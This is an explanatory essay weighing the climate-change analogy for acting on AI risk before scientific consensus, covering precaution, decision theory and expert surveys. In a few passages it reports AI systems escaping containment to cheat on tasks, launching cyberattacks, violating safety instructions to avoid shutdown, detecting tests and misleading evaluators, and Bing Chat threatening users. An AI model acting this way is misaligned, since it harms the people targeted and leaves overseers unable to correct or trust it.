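# The climate change analogy for acting on AI risk before scientific certainty

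## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The climate change analogy is the argument that governments should act against catastrophic AI risk before scientists agree about it, because governments waited to act on climate change and the delay did harm. Its supporters add that AI is developing faster than the climate is changing, so the same delay would do more harm.

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI harms a whole society, or humanity, through misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The best-known supporters of the analogy work in or near AI. Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies that build the most capable systems. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT,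 helped lead the 2023 call for a pause in AI development. By autumn 2026 the comparison was common in newspapers. For example, The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) presented both threats as frightening and human-caused.

### Climate policy before certainty

The argument depends on four years of climate history. In 1988 two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess published climate research for governments. In their first report, delivered in 1990, its scientists sorted their findings by how sure they were.

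The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* stated as certain that human emissions were substantially raising the concentrations of greenhouse gases, and that this would warm the Earth's surface further. It calculated "with confidence" that emissions of carbon dioxide would have to fall at once by more than 60% to hold its concentration at the 1990 level. Its estimate of the rate of warming, about 0.3°C a decade if emissions went uncontrolled (with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C), rested only on model results. The main gaps in understanding concerned clouds, oceans, ice sheets, and the sources and sinks of the gases.

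The scientists also could not yet identify the human effect in the temperature record. The world had warmed by 0.3°C to 0.6°C in a century, which roughly fitted the models, but natural variability could produce a change of the same size. Most of the warming might have been natural, or natural variability might have been masking a larger human effect. The scientists thought unequivocal detection was "not likely for a decade or more".

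The summary also contained a reason not to wait for detection. Carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere so slowly that, even if all human emissions had stopped in 1990, about half of the human-caused increase would still be there in 2100. The longer emissions grew, the deeper the cuts needed to stabilise concentrations at any given level, so waiting would make a government's job harder.

Governments acted before the science was certain, at least on paper. They concluded the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change on 9 May 1992 and signed it in Rio de Janeiro that June, as the European Community noted when it approved the treaty. It came into force on 21 March 1994, according to the United Nations treaty record (1992), which also gives the May date. In the preamble, which follows the science closely, the parties accept that higher greenhouse gas concentrations "will" bring additional warming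 and that this "may" harm ecosystems and humankind (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*).

The phrase "a treaty before certainty" is accurate in a fairly narrow sense. Governments in 1992 did not know how much warming there would be, how fast it would come, where it would do the most harm, or whether they were already seeing it. But they did have a report in which scientists from many countries agreed on the mechanism.

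They also promised little. Developed countries agreed to adopt measures aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Two years before the treaty, the IPCC had warned that greenhouse gas concentrations would keep rising for centuries if emissions stayed at 1990 rates. Advocates can therefore cite this history as a success, because the treaty came early, or as a failure, because it was too weak for the problem the IPCC had described.

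### What governments agreed to in 1992

The precautionary principle is the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Versions differ in strength, but people usually have in mind the wording of two texts from 1992.

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, a non-binding statement from the Rio conference, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The principle covers serious damage even if it is reversible.

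The other text is Article 3.3 of the climate convention (UNFCCC), which is binding. It has the same trigger as the Rio Declaration, a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and almost the same phrase about certainty. Under it, parties should take measures to "anticipate, prevent or minimize the causes of climate change". Rio's rule against delay covers only cost-effective measures, while under the convention parties should take into account that measures should be cost-effective, "so as to ensure global benefits at the lowest possible ...". The convention also uses "should" where the declaration uses "shall".

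Both rules are modest. A government that follows them can still refuse to act because a measure costs too much or the threat is not serious enough, but it cannot give the lack of full certainty as its reason. Neither text requires anyone to prove that an activity is safe before starting it, though some advocates of AI regulation now ask for such proof.

### Climate as a model and climate as a warning

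Advocates use this history in two ways. Some treat climate as an example to follow, because governments set up a scientific panel and signed a treaty while real doubts remained, and they can do the same for AI. Others treat it as a mistake to avoid, because the damage built up for decades after scientists gave warning. The first use assumes that climate policy worked at least in part, and the second assumes that it failed. A person can hold both views, but only by separating the early institutions from the emissions cuts, which were late and insufficient.

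Most of the prominent statements from 2023 and 2024 are warnings. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, asks readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He takes the figure from a survey of AI researchers. He then discusses *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect such an object but lose out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and denial. The film satirized the response to climate change, but Tegmark calls it "an even better parody of humanity's reaction to the rise of AI".

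Most of his essay lists excuses, each restated as a remark about the asteroid: it does not exist, it will not arrive for a long time, it distracts from more pressing problems, and it is too valuable to deflect. He replies to the excuse about timing that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, is a shorter-term issue than climate change. He replies to the excuse about distraction that nobody would keep quiet about a real asteroid just to keep attention on the climate.

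This is a good account of how people might dismiss a true warning, but it is less useful for deciding whether a warning is true, because people also deny and mock false alarms. The argument also relies more on the asteroid than on the climate, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit. Tegmark takes his example of humanity behaving well from biology instead. In an interview with Griffiths (2023) before speaking at a public debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat, he praised biologists for helping to ban biological weapons in the 1970s and for refusing to clone humans.

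Bengio's argument in the same June 2023 interviews is brief and more tightly reasoned. When Griffiths asked why he thought human-level AI might be near, Bengio said he did not really know when it would come, but that even a date 20 years off would worry him because preparation takes time. He pointed to the decades that people had needed "to do not much against climate change", and argued that the work had to start whether human-level AI was three years away or thirty.

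The argument is about lead time. Waiting to act on AI risk is safe only while the danger is further away than the time institutions need to build an adequate response. Climate change is evidence that building one can take decades. If it takes that long for AI, experts who expect the danger in three years and experts who expect it in twenty don't have to settle their disagreement first, because the advice in both cases is to start now.

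The argument is weakest in its assumption that there is something useful to do early. Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner and one of Bengio's opponents in the debate, rejected that assumption. He told Griffiths that nobody had yet invented the design that human-level AI would need, so asking for it to be safe was like "asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930". In his view, engineers would make the machines safe as they built them, and would not build them if they couldn't make them safe. This objection is stronger against technical safety work on unknown designs than against laws, inspectors and international agreements, which take years to set up whatever the design turns out to be.

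A year later the comparison appeared in *Science*, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Bengio and 24 co-authors, including Hinton. They made it in a single sentence, writing that climate change had taken decades to be acknowledged and confronted, and that "for AI, decades could be too long". They acknowledged in the abstract "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them, but still called for action because they judged that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. They gave no calculation to support this judgement.

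Bengio and colleagues proposed strict requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones and relax if progress slowed, so that optimists and pessimists could accept the same law. They also wanted the burden of proof to fall on developers, who would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. That goes well beyond the 1992 wording. They modelled it on aviation, medical devices and defence software, and used climate policy mainly as a reason to act quickly.

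In an interview tied to the British government's AI safety summit in autumn 2023, Hassabis used climate change as both a warning and a model. *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023), in the Guardian, reported his call for immediate action. The longer extracts in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* include his warning that the international community had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change, and that "we can't afford the same delay with AI". He wanted oversight to start with something like the IPCC, and later to add a joint research laboratory and perhaps an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. He was more guarded than the headlines suggest, saying that none of the regulatory analogies was "directly applicable" to AI and that the systems of the day were not yet a risk, though the next few generations might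 be.

### The comparison in 2026

More recent writers have put more weight on climate as an example. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, lists what forty years of effort have produced: the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, net-zero commitments, hundreds of billions of dollars for cutting emissions, and climate disclosures that Australian law now requires of listed companies. He writes that none of this is enough, but he thinks the world takes climate change seriously and barely does so with AI. Bengio described the climate response as "not much" in 2023, whereas Chatonsky treats it as a standard that AI policy fails to meet.

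Bengio may have moved towards this use. PulseAugur's *Yoshua Bengio warns of AI dangers, citing climate change efforts* relays a social-media post that quotes him as taking part in international efforts "to do something similar to what is being done for the climate". This is second-hand evidence from a news aggregator and deserves little weight.

Bengio's major public statements that autumn relied on recent cybersecurity incidents and on comparisons other than climate change. In the most notable incident, in July, OpenAI's models reportedly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, called such incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he cited nuclear arms control as a precedent. A week later he addressed the UN Security Council. The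 text he published, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, describes AI agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and launched coordinated cyberattacks. It compares AI with medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and never mentions the climate. Bengio still makes the precautionary argument in it: "Although the future remains uncertain and debated, the severity of these risks is extraordinary."

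According to an interviewer for TIME, he has also cited geo-engineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, as a technology that people chose not to develop or use because the uncertainty and possible harm were too great. In some ways this precedent fits AI better than emissions do, because geo-engineering, like superintelligence, is something that people can still decline to build, while emissions are a by-product of an economy that already exists.

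Writers who link AI risk and climate change don't all want the same policy. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious and regard the reckless expansion of computing in the race for human-level AI as the bigger threat.

### The argument as numbered premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

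1. Scientists gave governments credible warnings about climate change before the evidence was complete, and the delay that followed was costly.
2. AI risk is like climate change in four respects: the harm could be severe, it could be irreversible, institutions respond slowly, and those who create the risk collect the gains while the public bears the cost.
3. If two risks are alike in these respects, delay that was costly with one will probably be costly with the other.
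4. So governments should not wait for scientific consensus before they act on AI risk.

The IPCC's 1990 finding that delay makes deeper cuts necessary supports the first premise, because it explains why delay does some harm even if policy later catches up. All four similarities in the second premise appear in the *Science* paper. Bengio and colleagues write about large-scale loss of life and possible extinction, irreversible loss of human control, governance that lags behind the technology, and companies "reaping the rewards of AI development while leaving society to deal with the consequences".

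The fourth step is that governments should act without scientific consensus. This is a larger request than acting without certainty, and the 1992 climate treaty is not a precedent for it. Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts, based on evidence they have examined, and it is weaker than certainty. In 1992 governments agreed not to wait for certainty, but they already had a consensus on the basic mechanism of warming.

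The conclusion might be right even if AI is a poor match for climate change. If a harm would be grave and permanent, and the measures against it are not too burdensome, then a lack of agreement could be a bad reason to wait. Bengio argues this directly in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* when he asks of machines smarter than humans, "Can we collectively take that chance while we are not sure?" The history of the IPCC cannot settle whether uncertainty justifies early action, which is a question for decision theory.

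That history does provide evidence about how long governments take to act and what agreements they will sign while scientists are still unsure. Showing that AI is unlike climate change weakens that evidence, but is not itself a reason to wait. Even if the two are alike, advocates still have to say which measures are worth taking.

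## Does uncertainty justify acting now?

People who run dangerous operations do not wait for proof of danger. A sensible ship's captain slows down after an iceberg warning, even if the ship would probably miss the ice. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states this as a general rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

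A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called talk of existential risk from AI fearmongering, and Price objected to how it treated the burden of proof. Following another philosopher, Heather Douglas, he compared an emergency room with a criminal court. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is much worse. Courts put most of the burden of proof on the prosecution, and so let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is much worse. With AI, Price argued, wrongly dismissing a threat to eight billion people would be so bad that those who want to dismiss it need by far the stronger case. He suggested commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He took no position on whether AI is that dangerous.

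This is a persuasive argument for studying the possibility of an AI catastrophe, even for someone who thinks one is unlikely. But a government also has to decide how much to spend and on which measures, and for that it needs to know what each measure costs and how much it would reduce the danger.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost society 1,000 units and has a 5% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 50 units. If a measure costing 10 units would halve that chance, it would reduce the expected loss by 25 units. Acting now would then have an expected net gain of 15 units.

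The government could instead wait for proof before paying for the measure, and it would then pay nothing if there is no danger. In the 5% of cases where the catastrophe is coming, the measure has an even chance of preventing it. That is worth 500 units, or 490 after the cost, but only if the proof comes in time. If the chance of timely proof is q, waiting gains 5% of 490 times q, or 24.5q, which beats acting now only if q is above about 61%.

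| Chance of catastrophe | Cost of measure | Gain from acting now | Waiting is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 15 | 61% |
| 5% | 1 | 24 | 96% |
| 1% | 10 | −5 | any value |
| 1% | 1 | 4 | 80% |

Bengio has written that scientific decision theory leads to the precautionary principle. In this example, it does so only if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%, where the expected benefit of the 10-unit measure exceeds its cost. At 1%, the measure has an expected net loss of 5 units. The case for acting depends on the probability of catastrophe, the cost of the measure and the timing of the evidence, and people who agree that the future is uncertain can still disagree about all three.

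The 2% threshold also falls as the stakes rise. If the catastrophe cost 100,000 units instead of 1,000, the same measure would be worth taking if the chance of catastrophe were 0.02%. This example illustrates Price's rule and leads to the best-known objection.

### Pascal's wager

If the possible loss grows without limit, the probability needed to justify acting falls toward zero, and any sacrifice seems justified to prevent any imaginable disaster. Critics compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely he is to exist, because the penalty for wrongly not believing is infinite.

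In July 2024, Bengio answered the comparison to Pascal's wager by pointing out that the probabilities are not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. The argument also doesn't need an infinite loss, because many outcomes short of extinction would be bad enough. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people who have learned to think with numbers can cope with chances of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion.

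This is a good reply to the charge of Pascalian reasoning, because the example above uses a finite loss and everyday odds, and acting is still the better choice at 5%. However, the reply depends on the 5% figure not being hundreds of times too high.

### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no estimate of the probability of extinction by AI should inform policy, because forecasters have no good way to justify one to a sceptic. Insurers can point to past accidents, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by combining a physical model with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model for technological progress and the loss of control over AI.

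That leaves the forecaster's track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor show is little help. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So a forecaster can have an excellent record while routinely giving one-in-a-million dangers a probability of one in a hundred.

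The estimates also differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, in which participants tried to persuade one another, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median forecasting specialist gave 0.38%. In the worked example, acting now gains 5 units if the experts' figure is used and loses about 8 if the forecasters' figure is used.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio proposed handling such disagreement by averaging the expected harm over a range of probabilities, for example from a poll of experts. This is reasonable for someone who has to decide, but the result depends on who answers the poll. He has since accepted that polls alone are not enough to drive policy, though he thinks they are an important signal.

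Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and they don't think a guess qualifies. They therefore put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions, while Price puts it on those who want to dismiss the risk. Price worries about failing to prevent a catastrophe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor worry about people giving up freedoms for a danger that wasn't there. It seems possible to accept both positions if Price's burden applies to whether governments investigate and prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor's applies to whether they coerce.

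If nobody can justify an estimate of 5%, though, an estimate of 0.01% is also unjustified, so the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. That claim is also a forecast about AI catastrophe, and they left the argument for it to a later essay.

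### Choosing without probabilities

When nobody knows the odds, one rule for making a decision is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, illustrated it with a choice between two options. The first will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the bullet is, you should take the second.

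Applied everywhere, maximin would be absurdly timid. Gardiner defends it only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out:

1. Nobody has reliable knowledge of how likely the outcomes are.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
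4. The threats are realistic.

Gardiner took the first three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. He thought climate change met the conditions, partly because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, looked manageable for the world economy.

AI fits the first condition well if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and human extinction clearly fits the third. The second is much harder to meet, because many people care a great deal about what advanced AI might bring. Even Bengio accepts that humanity could benefit immensely if it solved control and coordination. A less demanding approach is to give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else, as Lara Buchak does in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). Someone who reasoned this way would take the measure in the worked example even if the chance of the worst case were somewhat below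 2%, but would still reject it if the chance were low enough.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised broad versions of the precautionary principle for two decades. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues against the strong form, which requires anyone whose activity creates a risk to prove that the activity is safe. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists adopted wording of this kind at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. Sunstein calls the strong form "literally paralyzing" because both regulation and inaction create risks. A regulator who applied it consistently to AI could not approve a system that might be dangerous, or hold back one that might find a cure. He thinks people believe the principle guides them only because they notice some risks and overlook others. In particular, they feel losses more keenly than benefits they never received.

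The objection is much weaker against the modest wording of the 1992 treaty. Sunstein doesn't reject all precaution. In *Laws of Fear* he proposed a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks, and he developed the idea in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), which includes AI among its examples. He argues there that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains don't differ hugely, and caution isn't extremely costly.

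Sunstein gives a good reason for keeping the maximin rule narrow. Suppose a society faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many serious but lesser dangers, some of them 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first of the 20 and have nothing left for the likely dangers. But Sunstein ends closer to Bengio than his reputation suggests. Where the odds of a real catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable for AI, as for pandemics and climate change, and he accepts that this may lead to too many precautions.

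### What delay would cost

Sunstein also warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Bengio replies that slowing down mostly postpones the gains. He would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later than double everyone's life expectancy at the risk of everyone dying. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a later cure does not help the people who die before it arrives, and their loss counts against the measure. In the worked example, with the chance at 5%, the measure stops being worthwhile once its full cost, including the benefits it delays, reaches 25 units.

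How much useful work a precautionary measure would delay depends on which AI systems it covers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein structures whose results more than 3 million researchers now use. Because AlphaFold is specialised, a rule limited to the most capable general-purpose systems would not have covered it. The report also describes chemistry laboratories where AI agents have made materials discovery more than ten times faster. Limits on autonomous agents could well slow that work. Supporters of precaution can therefore make their case much more easily if they say exactly which systems they want to restrict.

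### The evidence dilemma

The panel is pessimistic about q, the chance in the worked example that proof comes in time. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions well, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the assessment of general-purpose AI that Bengio chairs, gives more space to the opposite danger, that early measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or harmful.

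The panel also found that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. If so, a developer could run more tests and still not learn whether a system is safe, which is another reason to doubt that q is high.

Governments can raise q without knowing the probability of catastrophe. They can pass laws early that take effect only when AI reaches set capabilities, as Bengio and his co-authors proposed in *Science* in 2024, so that they don't have to spend years legislating after the proof arrives. They can also make companies disclose what they know.

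*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government which insists on strong evidence before it regulates AI may never get that evidence, because companies hold so much of it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. A record without disasters can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

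Casper and colleagues also compare recent arguments against AI regulation with statements from earlier disputes, including a 1990 paper in which the physicist Fred Singer called the science behind climate action "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The comparison is uncomfortable for anyone who asks for more evidence about AI, but it cannot show that they are wrong. Singer was right that the science was uncertain in 1990. If one accepts the case for early climate policy, his mistake was to treat that uncertainty as a sufficient reason to wait.

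Casper and colleagues argue mainly against *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. All 17, with three others, returned to the subject in *Science* in 2025, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. In the 2024 article, they wrote that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They set milestones for reaching that standard, including a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. Casper and colleagues find these milestones too vague, and object that the article did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of the 17.

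The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They concede that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. Bommasani and colleagues want a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether governments should compel companies to provide these now.

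Casper and colleagues have the better argument on that narrower question. In the worked example, when the chance of catastrophe is only 1%, adopting the 10-unit measure now loses 5 units. Suppose the government waits instead, and a reporting duty that costs 1 unit raises q from 30% to 60%. The duty adds about 1.5 units to the value of waiting, which is more than it costs, so it is worth adopting even though the risk is too low to justify the main measure.

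### From reporting duties to a prohibition

Casper and colleagues list 15 such goals, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one. They acknowledge that companies may fear that paperwork will lead to real restrictions, but reply that rules would tighten only if the information persuaded policymakers that tighter rules were needed.

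The Statement on Superintelligence is at the other end of the range. The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, published it in October 2025, and Bengio signed it. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and strong public support.

In the climate treaty, governments agreed that they need not wait for full certainty before acting against a threat. The Statement would instead make developers wait to build superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Supporters of this prohibition can argue that disagreement about whether a technology would escape human control is a good reason not to build it. Critics can answer that agreement might never come, which would make a conditional ban permanent.

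Supporters of a ban also have to justify far greater losses than supporters of a reporting duty do. In the worked example, a ban that removed the entire 5% risk would be worth at most 50 units, before subtracting the benefits of superintelligence that it would prevent. The ban's supporters therefore need to show that the catastrophe would be much worse than the example assumes, or that people could get most of those benefits from AI that falls short of superintelligence.

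## Is AI risk like climate change in the ways that matter?

Critics of the analogy usually point out that climate scientists have models they can test and almost all agree on the cause of warming, while AI researchers have no comparable models or consensus about AI risk. Other differences, such as the speed of AI development, are reasons to act sooner.

### Models and data

In a podcast interview in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen said he had been asking well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. As far as he could tell, nobody had produced one in two decades of worry. He argued that people who fear climate change or a pandemic can show a sceptic their models, which researchers then test against data. In a column carried by Advisor Perspectives that November, he added that AI pessimists lack the large body of peer-reviewed research behind climate arguments.

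Cowen also pointed out that financial markets showed no sign of doom. Traders who expected a catastrophe could bet against shares and profit before it happened, yet few did. This is weaker evidence, because the bet pays only if prices fall well before the catastrophe, so a trader who expects a sudden one has little to gain.

In 2024, Bengio conceded the main difference from climate change, which is that nobody can simulate AI futures as climatologists simulate future climates, because nobody has quantitative models of scientific progress in AI and the political changes around it. He would trust experts' estimates to some extent, much as he trusts economists' long-term predictions. He also relies on a qualitative argument that superintelligence is plausible and could acquire dangerous goals in many ways, most simply if a person gave it those goals.

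That is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments can ignore a risk until somebody models it. But in 1990 the IPCC could tell governments how deeply they had to cut emissions to hold carbon dioxide levels in the atmosphere steady, whereas nobody can say how far a given limit on computing power would reduce the chance of losing control of AI. The lack of models therefore weakens the case for costly measures much more than the case for research and preparation.

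Modelling has advanced since Cowen's challenge. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and compared two approaches. In one, modellers break a scenario such as a cyberattack into steps and use past data to estimate the danger without AI. They then ask experts, or language models standing in for them, how much AI adds to the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage. The other uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Modellers use it to estimate whether a risk has crossed a threshold that would trigger a response such as an audit.

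So there are now models of AI risk, at least for misuse. Cowen's demand that they be tested against data is still unmet, because the catastrophes in question have not happened.

Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, which can greatly change their estimates. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI system has a 50% chance of managing each. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if a system that can manage one step can manage them all. Jackson and colleagues think the steps are probably highly correlated, since a system that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection too.

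One proposal is to run several models of AI risk and compare the results, as climate scientists do. This would help, but climate scientists can also check their models against measured temperatures. AI risk models may agree only because they rely on the same experts' guesses.

AI researchers have directly observed some of the behaviour that worries them. The United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs, reported in July 2026 that AI systems in laboratories had violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards goals on their own, will follow instructions, and said evidence of violations was accumulating. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the risks were already "too high" (UN News, 2026).

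In 1990, climate scientists were certain of the mechanism but could not yet detect its effect. AI researchers are in almost the reverse position, because they have detected disobedience on a small scale but disagree about whether it could grow into a catastrophe. A laboratory test shows that a system can disobey, but not how often it will in ordinary use. The results still strengthen the case for early action, because LeCun and others had expected engineers to build machines that were subservient by design.

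### Agreement among experts

The best-known recent measure of agreement about climate change is *Greater than 99% Consensus on Human Caused Climate Change in the Peer-Reviewed Scientific Literature*, by Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021). They randomly sampled 3,000 of the 88,125 climate papers from 2012 onwards that they had identified, and found four that expressed doubt that humans were causing the warming. Many of the abstracts took no position on the cause, but the share in agreement stays above 99% when those are excluded.

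For AI there are surveys instead. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covered authors from two leading machine learning conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues extended it to six publication venues in October 2023 and posted the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In both years they asked some of the researchers how likely future AI advances were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how many answered that question in 2023 and their mean answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a standing panel of experts in May and June 2026, using a different definition of catastrophe.

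| Survey | Respondents | Event | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 contacted (17%) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 of about 20,000 contacted (15%); 1,321 answered this question | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

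Tegmark's asteroid essay relies on the 2022 survey for the statement that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. Two of the survey's results come close to this, but both questions cover more than extinction. In one, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as an example. In the other, the median answer was a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment through a failure to control AI.

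The second result is also odd, because the median for the same harm from AI advances of any kind was 5%, and an event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. AI Impacts suggests that the inconsistency may come from chance differences between the groups who saw each question, or from a common error in which people judge a more detailed story to be more probable.

Lynas and his co-authors counted how often published papers dispute an explanation of warming that has already happened, and scientists have had decades to test that explanation. Grace and her colleagues collected researchers' guesses about human extinction, which may never happen. The median of 5% is the middle estimate of how likely extinction is, not the share of researchers who believe in the danger. If every researcher answered 5%, they would all agree that extinction was unlikely.

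The climate consensus is also about what causes warming, not whether it will be catastrophic. A poll asking climate scientists how likely warming is to destroy civilisation would be more comparable to the AI surveys, and there is no reason to expect 99% agreement on that.

Some critics doubt the surveys. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey. He objected that many questions were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk.

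Another worry is that frightened researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this well. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. But that last finding also suggests that special knowledge had little effect on the estimate.

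The wording of the question also affected the answers. Respondents in 2023 put a 50% chance on machines being able to outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about machines being able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues say the answers are not a reliable guide to the truth, and that AI researchers may lack skill in forecasting.

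The surveys show that some people in the field also worry about AI risk, which is enough to justify investigating it. But they don't show a scientific consensus that AI will cause a catastrophe, and this difference from climate change weakens the case for strong measures.

The lack of consensus also makes "denier" a poor word for critics. Tegmark complained of "denialism" about AI risk in his interview with Griffiths. A climate denier rejects a finding that nearly all the relevant research supports. In the 2022 survey, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. They may have been overconfident, but they weren't rejecting an established finding. The label would be fairer for someone who insisted that AI systems never act against their instructions.

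### Whether anyone knows the cure

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, told Reuters in May 2023 that it is easy to say people should stop burning carbon to address climate change, but that it was not at all clear to him what they should do about AI.

If Hinton is right, governments have less reason to commit to any particular technical fix and more reason to pay for research early, since a solution nobody has found will take longer to deliver than one that is ready. But AI also has a remedy as simple as his remedy for warming, which is to stop building the most dangerous systems. In both cases, the hard part is getting rivals to comply. Bengio writes that if countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, they could avoid any experiment with a real risk of producing uncontrolled AI, and would not strictly need to solve the technical problem.

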